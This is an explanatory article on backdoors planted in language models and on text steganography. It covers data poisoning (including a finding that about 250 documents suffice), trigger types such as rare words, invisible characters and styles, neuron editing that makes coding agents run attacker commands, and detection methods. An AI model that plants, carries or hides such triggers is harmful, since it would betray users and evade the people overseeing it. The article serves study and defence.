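# Backdoors in language models and their link to text steganography: attacks, detection and defence

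## What are a backdoor, a hidden message and steganalysis?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has trained or edited into a language model and that stays dormant until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears in the input. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside innocent-looking material, such as an ordinary email, so that an onlooker has no reason to think there is a message. Steganalysis is the task of deciding whether a given text contains something hidden. Research on backdoors and research on steganography developed separately. Cryptographers took up steganography in the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers began planting backdoors in neural networks more than thirty years later.

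### Tokens, probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. A program can also use next-token probabilities to classify text. For example, it can add "The sentiment is:" after a review and choose whichever of "positive" and "negative" is more probable as the next token.

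Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is the inverse of the probability the model gives the whole text, with an $n$-th root so that long texts do not score worse merely for being long:

$$\text{Perplexity}(w_{1:n}) = P(w_{1:n})^{-1/n}$$

In the textbook's example "all" is followed by "the" with probability 0.77, so the perplexity of those two tokens is $\sqrt{1/(0.44 \times 0.77)}$, or about 1.7. "All of", where "of" has a probability of only 0.02, scores about 10.7. Fluent text scores low. A gibberish trigger or a clumsily written hidden message tends to score high, which makes perplexity a cheap first test for either. (Scores from models that cut text into tokens differently do not compare well, as Jurafsky and Martin warn.)

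A backdoor can enter a language model during pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge by repeatedly predicting the next token in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, usually a much smaller set chosen for a particular task.

### A model with two policies

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. A developer fine-tunes a model to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include their own guess ("I think the answer is Quito"), but the training answers are correct regardless. An attacker poisons a fraction of the training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changing the answer to agree with the user. After training on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples, the model still gives Lima as the capital of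 Peru, whatever the user suggests. But if the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:" and the user suggests Quito, the model agrees.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define such a model as one that executes a conditional policy. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $T$ for the trigger. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

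Here $p_b$ is the baseline distribution, which describes the model's ordinary behaviour, and $p_t$ is the target distribution, which describes the behaviour the attacker wants. The target behaviour can be a fixed output, such as the same sentence every time, or one that varies with the request, such as insecure code. The trigger $T$ can be a literal phrase, a topic, a writing style or an encoded signal. Many papers call the target behaviour the "payload", but in steganography that word means the hidden message.

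The formula simplifies by treating a trigger as all-or-nothing. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed backdoored models random subsets of their trigger's tokens and found that part of a trigger often works too. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model they tried, a single token set off the target behaviour about half the time.

A tester is very unlikely to find a trigger by trial and error unless something narrows the search. In Khilar's worked example, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. There are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ possible four-token strings, so a tester who tried a million per second would need about 185,000 years to try them all.

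### Three measurements

Suppose a shop sorts its product reviews with a sentiment classifier, and somebody has planted a backdoor that makes it rate any review naming the fictional Brindle kettle as positive. This kind of attack is familiar. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) shows a classifier that rates a glowing film review positive, but rates it negative when the word "Entirely" is added at the start. The shop's tester, who knows that the kettle's name is the trigger, runs 1,200 reviews through the classifier and counts the results.

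| Test reviews | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, naming the kettle | 192 | 8 | 200 |
| Negative, not naming it | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Positive, not naming it | 470 | 30 | 500 |

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, here 192 out of 200, or 96%. The tester left out positive reviews of the kettle because a classifier without a backdoor would also label them positive, so including them would inflate the rate.

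The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. The attacker wants *negative* reviews labelled positive, so the rate here is 20 out of 500 untriggered negative reviews, or 4%. Counting every untriggered review labelled positive would give 490 out of 1,000, but nearly all of those labels are correct. All 20 errors may be ordinary classifier mistakes rather than misfires of the backdoor, and checking this requires a comparison with an unpoisoned classifier on the same reviews.

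Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Here it is 480 plus 470 out of 1,000, or 95%. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the same count-based formulas for attack success and clean accuracy, and treats high clean accuracy as the condition for a backdoor to stay hidden. If one review in a thousand mentions the kettle, the backdoor can change the shop's overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which a routine test would miss.

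The false trigger rate is easier to interpret when the target behaviour is something a model would hardly ever do unprompted. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) concerns agents, which are models that operate software tools, backdoored to send private data to an attacker. On 5,000 general-purpose queries per configuration, one-word triggers misfired on 0.8–1.2% of queries, depending on the model, and two-word combinations on 0.2–0.3%. Attack success stayed above 94% throughout. These rates are low for an experiment, but even with two-word triggers, a service that handled a million queries a day would have 2,000 to 3,000 misfires daily, any of which somebody might notice.

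Clean accuracy is harder to measure when the model writes free text, because a good answer can take many forms. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) counts an output as correct if its score against a single reference answer reaches 0.85. By that rule, seven backdoored models had a clean accuracy of 15–18%, although their average scores on the same kind of output were around 72–73%. The low accuracy reflects the threshold more than damage from the backdoor. That damage is better measured by the gap between the backdoored model's results and those of its clean counterpart.

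### Who attacks, and what a defender holds

The attacker may be a supplier of data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) assumes an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will and who needs the model to behave normally otherwise. Such a person might edit public web pages that a developer later collects for pretraining, or might work for an outside contractor that writes fine-tuning data. A data supplier controls only the examples, and sometimes not even their labels.

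Someone who publishes a model for download has far more freedom, because they control the data, the training procedure and the finished weights (the numbers that training adjusts). So does a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a client. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that an attacker who controls the training code can also insert a backdoor, particularly when the owner outsources training. A well-meaning developer can also introduce a backdoor by unknowingly using data that someone else has poisoned.

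After planting a backdoor, the attacker still needs the trigger to reach the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. In the kettle example, however, the attacker doesn't need to control the inputs, because honest customers supply the trigger when they write the product's name in their reviews.

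Defenders differ just as much in what they have access to. A company that trained the model has the training data and can search it for poisoned examples. Someone who downloaded the model has the weights but usually not the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues ask what a defender can learn from the model files alone, without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour. Khilar's auditor has the suspect model's weights, the original model it was fine-tuned from and about five clean fine-tunes for comparison, but does not run the suspect model, on the grounds that running it is the risk. A customer who rents a model over the internet can only send inputs and read outputs. Researchers call this black-box access. In white-box access, the defender can also read the model's weights and internal activity.

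The labels for a defender's access do not always match the scenario described. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a defender who has downloaded a model from a public repository yet has no access to its weights, even though the download contains them. Such a defender typically lacks the training data, a trusted original for comparison and perhaps the skill to use either. Query-only access better describes the position of a customer who rents the model. That customer cannot use a defence that needs weights, however well it scores.

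### The prisoners' problem

In 1984, Gustavus Simmons described a problem that is still used to introduce steganography. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may exchange letters, but the warden reads every one and will stop the correspondence at the first sign of a cipher. So they must hide the plan in letters that read as harmless chat.

Later accounts name the sender Alice and the receiver Bob, and give them a secret key agreed in advance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as three procedures. The first generates the key. The second uses the key, the secret message and the conversation so far to produce a stegotext, a text with the message hidden in it. The third uses the key and the same conversation to recover the message from the stegotext. The warden is usually assumed to know the method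 and lack only the key.

In a simple example, Alice hides a message by choosing between synonyms. She writes "We start early and take the big car", but she could have written "begin" for "start" and "large" for "big". These two choices give four possible sentences, enough to encode two bits. Bob reads the bits using a key, which lists the word in each pair that stands for 1. A warden who knows the method but not the key sees a sentence that anybody might have written. Decoding a sentence into bits doesn't prove that it contains a message, because an ordinary text with no message in it (a cover text) would also decode to a pair of bits.

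Simmons's own solution hid the message in the letters' authentication instead of their wording. His warden was active, meaning he might alter letters or forge new ones, whereas a passive warden only reads them. The prisoners therefore insisted on adding check bits to each message to prove who had sent it. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons explains that the prisoners can divert $l$ of the $r$ authentication bits to a covert channel, which leaves $r-l$ for authentication and does not affect the open message. With 20 check bits, a forger's blind guess passes about once in a million tries. Diverting eight of them weakens this protection, so that a guess passes once in 4,096 tries. Simmons also showed that, under conditions he considered quite reasonable, detecting the covert channel could be made as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

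Cryptography alone would not have helped the prisoners. It protects the content of a message, but anyone can see that an encrypted message is there, and a warden or censor can block it without reading it. Watermarking, like steganography, puts information into a carrier, but its purpose is to establish who owns a text or where it came from. A watermark may be visible, but it has to survive editing by an adversary who wants to destroy it without spoiling the text, whereas a hidden message fails as soon as anyone suspects it. The two techniques can overlap, since a steganographic method can serve a watermark's purpose. According to one story, Margaret Thatcher, tired of leaks from her cabinet in the 1980s, ordered word processors that encoded each user's identity in the spacing between words.

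### Telling the altered from the ordinary

In steganalysis, the warden only has to decide whether a letter contains a hidden message, whereas a codebreaker has to read it. She can err by passing a stegotext or by flagging an ordinary letter. Alice's choice of synonyms can give her away. Suppose people write "start" nine times in ten where "begin" would also do. If Alice chooses between them using random secret bits, she writes "start" about half the time. One such choice is weak evidence, but over a hundred of them the warden would expect about 90 "starts" from an ordinary correspondent and finds about 50 from Alice. Alice can avoid this by choosing words with the same frequencies as ordinary writing. If stegotexts and cover texts follow exactly the same distribution, the warden can do no better than guess.

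Much the same test applies to backdoors, namely whether someone without the secret can tell an altered model from an ordinary one. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which deals with image classifiers, treats the stealth of a backdoor as the difficulty of distinguishing the backdoored system from a benign one. Researchers can't observe that difficulty directly, but they can measure the traces an attack leaves in a model's inputs, internal features and parameters. A backdoor that is hard to detect in one of these places may be easy to detect in another. In the theoretical work that Khilar reviews, detectability depends on how often the model's behaviour deviates, how far the trigger stands out statistically and how much complexity the auditor can handle. Similar considerations apply to a warden checking letters for hidden messages.

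## How does poisoned training plant a backdoor?

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data alone, without interfering with the training procedure. The developer trains the model as usual on a dataset that contains some poisoned examples, and the model learns to predict them along with the rest of the data.

### The loss on a mixed training set

Training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to reduce a number called the loss. For an example with input $x$ and desired output $y$, the usual loss is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. It is close to zero when the model gives $y$ a probability near one, and grows as that probability falls.

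Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, define a backdoor by three choices. The map $\tau$ puts the trigger into an input, the map $\pi$ replaces the desired output with the target behaviour, and the poison rate $\rho$ sets how many examples get this treatment. From a clean training set $D$ the attacker picks a subset $S$ of $\rho|D|$ examples, applies both maps to copies of them and adds the copies to the training data. The total loss is then a sum over both sets:

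$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in S} -\log p_\theta(\pi(y) \mid \tau(x))$$

The developer intended only the first sum. The training program has no way to tell the two apart and reduces the total.

Every input in the second sum contains the trigger, and almost none in the first sum does. A flexible enough model can therefore make both sums small by learning two policies, one for inputs with the trigger and one for all others.

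The same poison would have very little effect without a trigger. Suppose an attacker relabels 1% of negative reviews as positive and changes nothing else. The loss is lowest when the model gives a negative review about a 1% chance of being positive, so it still labels the review negative. But if the relabelled reviews all contain a word that appears nowhere else, every training example with that word is labelled positive, and the model minimises its loss by predicting "positive" whenever the word appears.

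### Why a few examples are enough

A simple classifier shows how poisoning changes the weights. It adds up the weights of the words in a review to get a score $s$, then converts $s$ into a probability that the review is positive, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A review that calls a kettle "awful" scores $-4$, which gives a probability of 1.8%. The attacker adds ten such reviews to the training data, each containing the made-up word "zellin" and labelled positive. If $w$ is the weight on "zellin", these reviews score $-4 + w$. At the start $w$ is zero, so each contributes a loss of about 4.

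Training could reduce this loss by raising the weight on "awful", but that would increase the loss on the thousands of clean negative reviews that also contain the word. Raising $w$ avoids this problem because no clean review contains "zellin". In the ideal case where only $w$ changes, the loss and accuracy on clean reviews stay the same. At $w = 8$, the poisoned reviews score $+4$, the probability of "positive" is 98.2%, and their combined loss has fallen from about 40 to about 0.2.

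The example also suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share. In one pass through the data, each poisoned review raises $w$ a little, and the clean reviews do not affect it. Adding 10,000 clean reviews therefore lowers the poisoned share without lowering $w$. In a real language model, the same weights serve many words and purposes, so later training on clean text can weaken the backdoor, and the poisoned examples can spoil some ordinary behaviour.

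Lyu observed something like the rise of $w$ inside real classifiers by looking at attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored sentiment classifier, a head that concentrated on the word "brilliant" in a clean review shifted to the trigger word "entirely" when the review contained it. Removing such heads improved the classifier's accuracy on triggered reviews, which is some evidence that they contribute to the backdoor.

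Poisoned training sometimes reduces clean accuracy more than it does in the toy example. When Syros and colleagues backdoored coding agents, the poisoned fine-tuning made the agents worse at ordinary coding. The poison may not be the only cause, since the paper cites recent work in which small coding models lost about five points after fine-tuning on clean data. A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, restored most or all of the lost performance and left the backdoor in place.

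### From street signs to human feedback

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this kind of attack in 2017 with BadNets, a set of backdoored image classifiers. One recognised street signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Other researchers soon applied the method to text classifiers, using an inserted word or sentence instead of a sticker. Lyu's more recent attack on clinical language models also inserts meaningless strings, such as "mn" and "cf", into medical notes and changes the labels to match.

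Models that can follow many kinds of instructions give attackers more to target. In 2023, Wan and colleagues poisoned the instruction-tuning data for T5, an early text-to-text model. Instruction-tuning data consists of example requests and good responses that teach a model to follow instructions. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the 2025 study by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, reports that as few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat phrases the attacker chose as negative.

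Rando and Tramèr, also in 2023, poisoned human feedback. In training from human feedback, people compare alternative responses, a developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and the reward model's scores then guide the training of the language model. An attacker among the people giving feedback can choose the harmful response whenever the request contains the trigger. The reward model learns to score harmful responses higher when the trigger is present, and training on those scores produces a language model that complies with harmful requests it would refuse without the trigger.

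Agents are also trained on records of earlier agents using live websites. An attacker who plants instructions on one of those sites can corrupt the records without access to the developer's files.

Many of these experiments reported the poison as a percentage of the training data and did not vary the amount of clean data. That left open whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or only a certain number of examples, which makes a very large difference for pretraining.

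### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio earlier scaling research had found optimal, so the smallest got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. To separate the effect of data quantity from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and ran each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

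The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a fixed trigger string. Each poisoned document contained an extract from an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it in a freshly pretrained model, whereas many other backdoors show up only after fine-tuning. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly nonsense.

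The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model but was no harder to poison. The backdoors appeared at about the same point in training across model sizes, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

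A second set of experiments trained the model to switch from English to German. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success again followed the number of poisoned examples that the model had trained on. Strings that merely resembled the trigger did not cause a switch. Only one arrangement made a clear difference. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch (the group of examples behind a single weight update) raised the number needed. Souly and colleagues hypothesise that the model needs a minimum number of successive updates that include poisoned examples.

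Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For every harmful request with the trigger and an answer, the training set contained one without the trigger and with a refusal. Without those refusals, the model could have lowered its loss by answering all harmful requests, which would have undone its safety training without creating a backdoor. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, gave similar results.

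To explain why larger models do not need more poison, Souly and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. The toy classifier suggests that clean text may not dilute the poison much.

The figure of 250 applies to a behaviour that is easy to teach, producing random tokens after a trigger. Every random token teaches the model the same thing, so one document supplies hundreds of repetitions. The experiments don't show that 250 documents would teach a model to carry out a complicated action in the right circumstances. The team tested no model above 13 billion parameters and did not try to get documents into a real developer's corpus. They also did not give their pretrained models the instruction and safety training that a commercial model receives. When they continued to train the language-switching models on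 clean text alone, for at least 1,700 more steps, attack success slowly declined.

### A fixed count in a growing corpus

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with a poison rate of 0.1%, the rate assumed in earlier work on pretraining. The last two rows extrapolate beyond what Souly and colleagues trained, assuming the number of poisoned documents stays constant.

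| Training corpus (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000042% | about 595,000 |
| 10 trillion | 0.0000042% | about 6 million |

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, the attacker's work stays the same as the corpus grows, while the number of places to insert one increases. If the attacker instead needed a fixed share, such as 0.1% of the data, the volume of poison required would protect large models. However, an attacker may be able to poison even a large share. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining corpus.

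A defence that relies on the poison being reasonably common fails in this setting. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 random documents from a corpus of 260 billion tokens, with an average of 1,000 tokens per document. If 0.1% of the documents were poisoned, she would expect to draw ten. If only 250 in the whole corpus were poisoned, her chance of drawing even one would be about 1%, and she would have to check some three million documents to raise it to 95%. Diluting the poison with clean data does not look promising either, given what happened with Llama. A filter that examines every document can still work if the poisoned ones are detectably unusual. The defender also has an advantage, as Souly and colleagues note, because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model.

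### Pretraining backdoors that survive later training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two of the open questions together: whether a pretraining backdoor lasts through clean post-training, and whether it can make an agent do something harmful. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, through fine-tuning on instructions and tool use, training on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

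The backdoor survived all three stages in the 4-billion-parameter agent. It was barely visible after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor visible. With a trigger that occurs naturally on the victim's machine, a certain kind of file path, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last stage. With a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, the final success rate was 10.5%.

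These percentages count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command, so a score of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate per attempt as low as about 8%. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for judging the danger, but it makes the numbers hard to compare with attack success rates reported elsewhere.

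Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack's final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest, although all three were trained on the same amount of text containing the same amount of poison. Ordinary performance did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

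At the 0.1% rate, Hu and colleagues poisoned 100 million of 100 billion training tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to produce gibberish. They also tried much lower rates, and their largest model still produced the command occasionally at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish. So a small, fixed amount of poison may leave some harmful behaviour in a finished agent, but the high success rates come from experiments that used far more.

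### Backdoors without a poisoned corpus

An attacker who publishes a model doesn't have to get poisoned documents into another developer's training data. Many people run modified versions of open models, which may be fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models. They may also add an adapter, a small file of extra weights, to a model they already have. Whoever made the modification could have trained a backdoor into it, so trusting the original model is not a reason to trust an adapter for it.

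*Kerkoporta* studies this kind of threat in coding agents. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes an open model on poisoned data and then publishes the checkpoint, the file of finished weights. The attacker then can't control who downloads it or which software they run it in. Across two models, three coding tools and three target behaviours, the highest attack success rate was 96.2%. Some of the backdoored models also beat the clean original on standard benchmarks, which would give people a reason to choose them. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security article from the same month, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

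An attacker with access to the weights may not need poisoned training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) that editing fewer than ten neurons can be enough. A neuron is a small unit inside the model that responds to certain patterns and makes certain next tokens more probable. Some neurons hardly ever respond to anything, and removing them makes almost no difference. The Lazarus method rewrites a few of these so that they stay inactive on ordinary text but respond to the trigger. Each one forces one token of a short command into the output. The attacker can calculate the new weights directly and then refine them with a few hundred training steps on those neurons alone. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026.

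In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from Nvidia, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer made the model produce the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the untriggered ones. The researchers fitted the edit on just 23 example sessions. They describe two larger models as equally vulnerable, but in their own results for one of these, Qwen3.6-27B, the same number of examples gave a success rate of 51%, and about 2,400 examples gave 83.7%.

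Most of these tests used recorded sessions and a harmless command that prints a marker. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), Nemotron produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions when it generated text freely, and in one set-up it did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. These figures measure how often the command appears in the output, not how often a complete attack would succeed. The edited Qwen passed 42.05% of the time on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, down from 46.59% before the edit. A buyer who didn't have the original model's score would be unlikely to find the lower score suspicious.

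Filtering the training data does not help against Lazarus, because the attack uses no poisoned examples. But the edit leaves traces in the weights, and Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify them. A detector built by one such agent caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints without access to the original model, and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. On a public hub with 10,000 models, ten of them edited, it would flag about nine of the edited models and about 970 clean ones. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in a Microsoft blog post that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

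### Cases outside research

Researchers planted every backdoor described above, and none of this work documents a case of someone using one to cause harm outside research. Microsoft says it has not seen any attacker use Lazarus, but that statement covers one technique, which the company had only just made public. Zeng and colleagues mention real security incidents involving AI agents, including an espionage campaign whose operators used Claude Code to automate parts of their attacks. But those attackers were misusing a working model, and the account does not involve a backdoor in its weights.

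Malicious software inside a model file is also different from a learned backdoor. The software runs when somebody opens the file, and conventional malware scanners can look for it, whereas the backdoor consists only of weights.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Victims have nothing to report if a backdoor's trigger has not yet appeared. Even after an agent ran a harmful command, an investigator would still have to work out whether the cause was a backdoor, a malicious instruction in something the agent had read, or an ordinary mistake. Attackers do have opportunities to plant backdoors. According to The Hacker News, insiders, thieves of account credentials, intruders in a company's build system and publishers on model hubs could all alter a checkpoint before anyone uses it.

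## What kinds of trigger can be hidden in text?

Text is harder to alter unnoticed than an image. A digital image stores each pixel's brightness as a number, often from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to some of these numbers leaves the picture looking the same, but an image classifier can still learn to respond to the pattern. Text cannot be changed in such small steps. As Chen, Salem and colleagues pointed out in *BadNL* (2021), adding 0.5 to the word "movie" is meaningless, and even a one-letter edit can spoil a sentence by turning "not" into "knot". An attacker can also put a patch in the corner of a photograph, where it covers nothing important, but a sentence has no obvious equivalent place.

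Attackers therefore look for changes that a model picks up but a reader misses or sees no reason to question. The table shows the main kinds, roughly from most to least visible, applied to the complaint "The kettle leaks and the lid sticks."

| Trigger | Toy sentence | What the model detects |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | The kettle leaks cf and the lid sticks. | A token that clean text hardly ever contains |
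| Inserted sentence | The kettle leaks and the lid sticks. I watched this 3D movie. | A fixed run of tokens |
| Look-alike letter | The kеttle leaks and the lid sticks. | A Cyrillic letter in place of the "e" in "kettle" |
| Sentence structure | When it is full, the kettle leaks. | The order of the clauses |
| Style | Lo, the kettle leaketh, and the lid thereof cleaveth. | Archaic wording throughout |
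| Emotion | The kettle leaks AGAIN and I am sick of this wretched lid! | Anger, however the writer expresses it |
| Name or topic | The Brindle kettle leaks and the lid sticks. | What the text is about |
| Date | It is March 2027. The kettle leaks and the lid sticks. | The stated year |

Researchers do not agree on names for these groups. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) separates explicit triggers, made of particular characters or sentences, from implicit ones, such as a style or a sentence structure. *Lethe* (2025) calls attacks that rely on meaning or grammar "triggerless", although they do have a trigger that is not a fixed string. The word "syntactic" usually refers to grammar, but *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses it for triggers made of particular tokens.

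### Rare words and inserted sentences

A rare or made-up word gives the model a clear signal, for the same reason that "zellin" worked in the toy classifier. But human readers see it as a typo or gibberish, and software can detect it too. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a filter for odd words flagged 78.5–83% of ordinary requests with "cf" added at the start. It flagged only 8–10% of requests that ended with "I watched this 3D movie", because every word in that sentence is common. A human reader might still notice that the sentence is unrelated to the request.

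A common word is less conspicuous, but it also appears in clean text, where it sets off the backdoor by accident. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this with a trigger word that changed to suit its context. A language model suggested a word to fill a gap in a film review, and the attack then looked for a real word whose numerical representation lay partway between that suggestion and a fixed, hidden trigger word. With a word halfway between the two, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time at the start of a review and 95.3% at the end. When the researchers used the language model's own suggestion, which suits the sentence best but carries no information about the hidden word, success fell to 50.3%.

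A trigger can also require several common words at once. The triggers in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* combine up to five ordinary terms from a specialist field, which can appear anywhere in the query. Requiring every word makes accidental activation less likely, but the attacker has to get them all into the input. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* tested a two-word trigger, with "instantly" in one part of the prompt and "frankly" in another. It worked on 86–92% of triggered instructions, depending on the model, while several other kinds of trigger in the same experiment exceeded 98%.

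Rare words can fail as well. In that experiment, the string "mn" usually worked on models that classified news articles or questions, but it worked at most 1% of the time on models that wrote free text. The attackers had poisoned only 1% of the training examples and put the string at random positions. Wei and colleagues poisoned 20% and got "cf" to work at least 91.5% of the time.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

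Some characters look the same on screen but have different codes. Others, such as the zero-width space, take up no room. Chen and colleagues borrowed the idea of hiding information in invisible characters from steganography and used these characters as triggers. They inserted a few into one word of a review. The classifier's tokenizer no longer recognised the word and replaced it with a marker for unknown text, which the classifier learned to associate with the target label. With 3% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 98.9% of triggered inputs from SST-5, a set of film reviews.

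Ten people compared 700 pairs of original and altered texts, covering seven kinds of trigger. They rated invisible characters best at preserving meaning, which is unsurprising because texts altered this way looked the same as the originals.

*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes two attacks, assuming an attacker who plants text on websites and controls no more than 3% of the training data. The first replaces a few letters with look-alikes, which also produces the marker for unknown text. Because a spell checker can catch look-alikes, the second uses a language model to write a sentence that continues the original text. Each trigger sentence is different, and all are fluent and relevant. The backdoored model detects the way the generator writes. To rule out the subject matter as the signal, the team trained with sentences about topics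 such as law and religion, then tested with sentences about the military and monsters.

In tests of both attacks, the trigger made a toxic-comment detector label abusive comments as harmless, an English–French translation model add a sentence about an election, and a question-answering model give a fixed wrong answer.

| Task | Look-alike letters: success (poisoned share) | Generated sentences: success (poisoned share) |
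|---|---|---|
| Toxic-comment detection | 98.65% (3%) | 97% (3%) |
| Translation | nearly 100% (0.05%) | 95.1% (under 0.5%) |
| Question answering | 91.12% (27 of about 92,000 examples) | 91–92% (421 examples) |

The translation data contained about 41 million sentence pairs, so even "under 0.5%" meant around 200,000 poisoned pairs. Using more natural text also made the attack less effective. A cruder generator, which tended to repeat itself, achieved 99.4% success in toxic-comment detection with only 1% of the data poisoned. Li and colleagues had expected this, since clumsier text is easier for the model to tell apart from ordinary text.

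These results are old, and the attacks worked on much smaller models than those in use today. Many current tokenizers break an unfamiliar character into bytes, so the model receives an unusual run of tokens instead of a marker for unknown text. The main weakness of character triggers is that routine cleaning can remove them, even when nobody suspects a backdoor, by stripping invisible characters or converting look-alikes to standard letters. The trigger's position in the sentence can also matter. When Li and colleagues trained the translator with three look-alikes at the start of a sentence, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time there but only 5.7% at the end.

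The generated-sentence trigger depends on machine-written text being distinguishable from the model's other inputs. Wei and colleagues tested a related trigger, text rewritten by ChatGPT, in four newer models that answered customer-support tickets. The false trigger rate was 15% in one model and between 73.5% and 97.5% in the other three. A likely reason is that polished support tickets already read much like ChatGPT's prose.

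### Sentence structure

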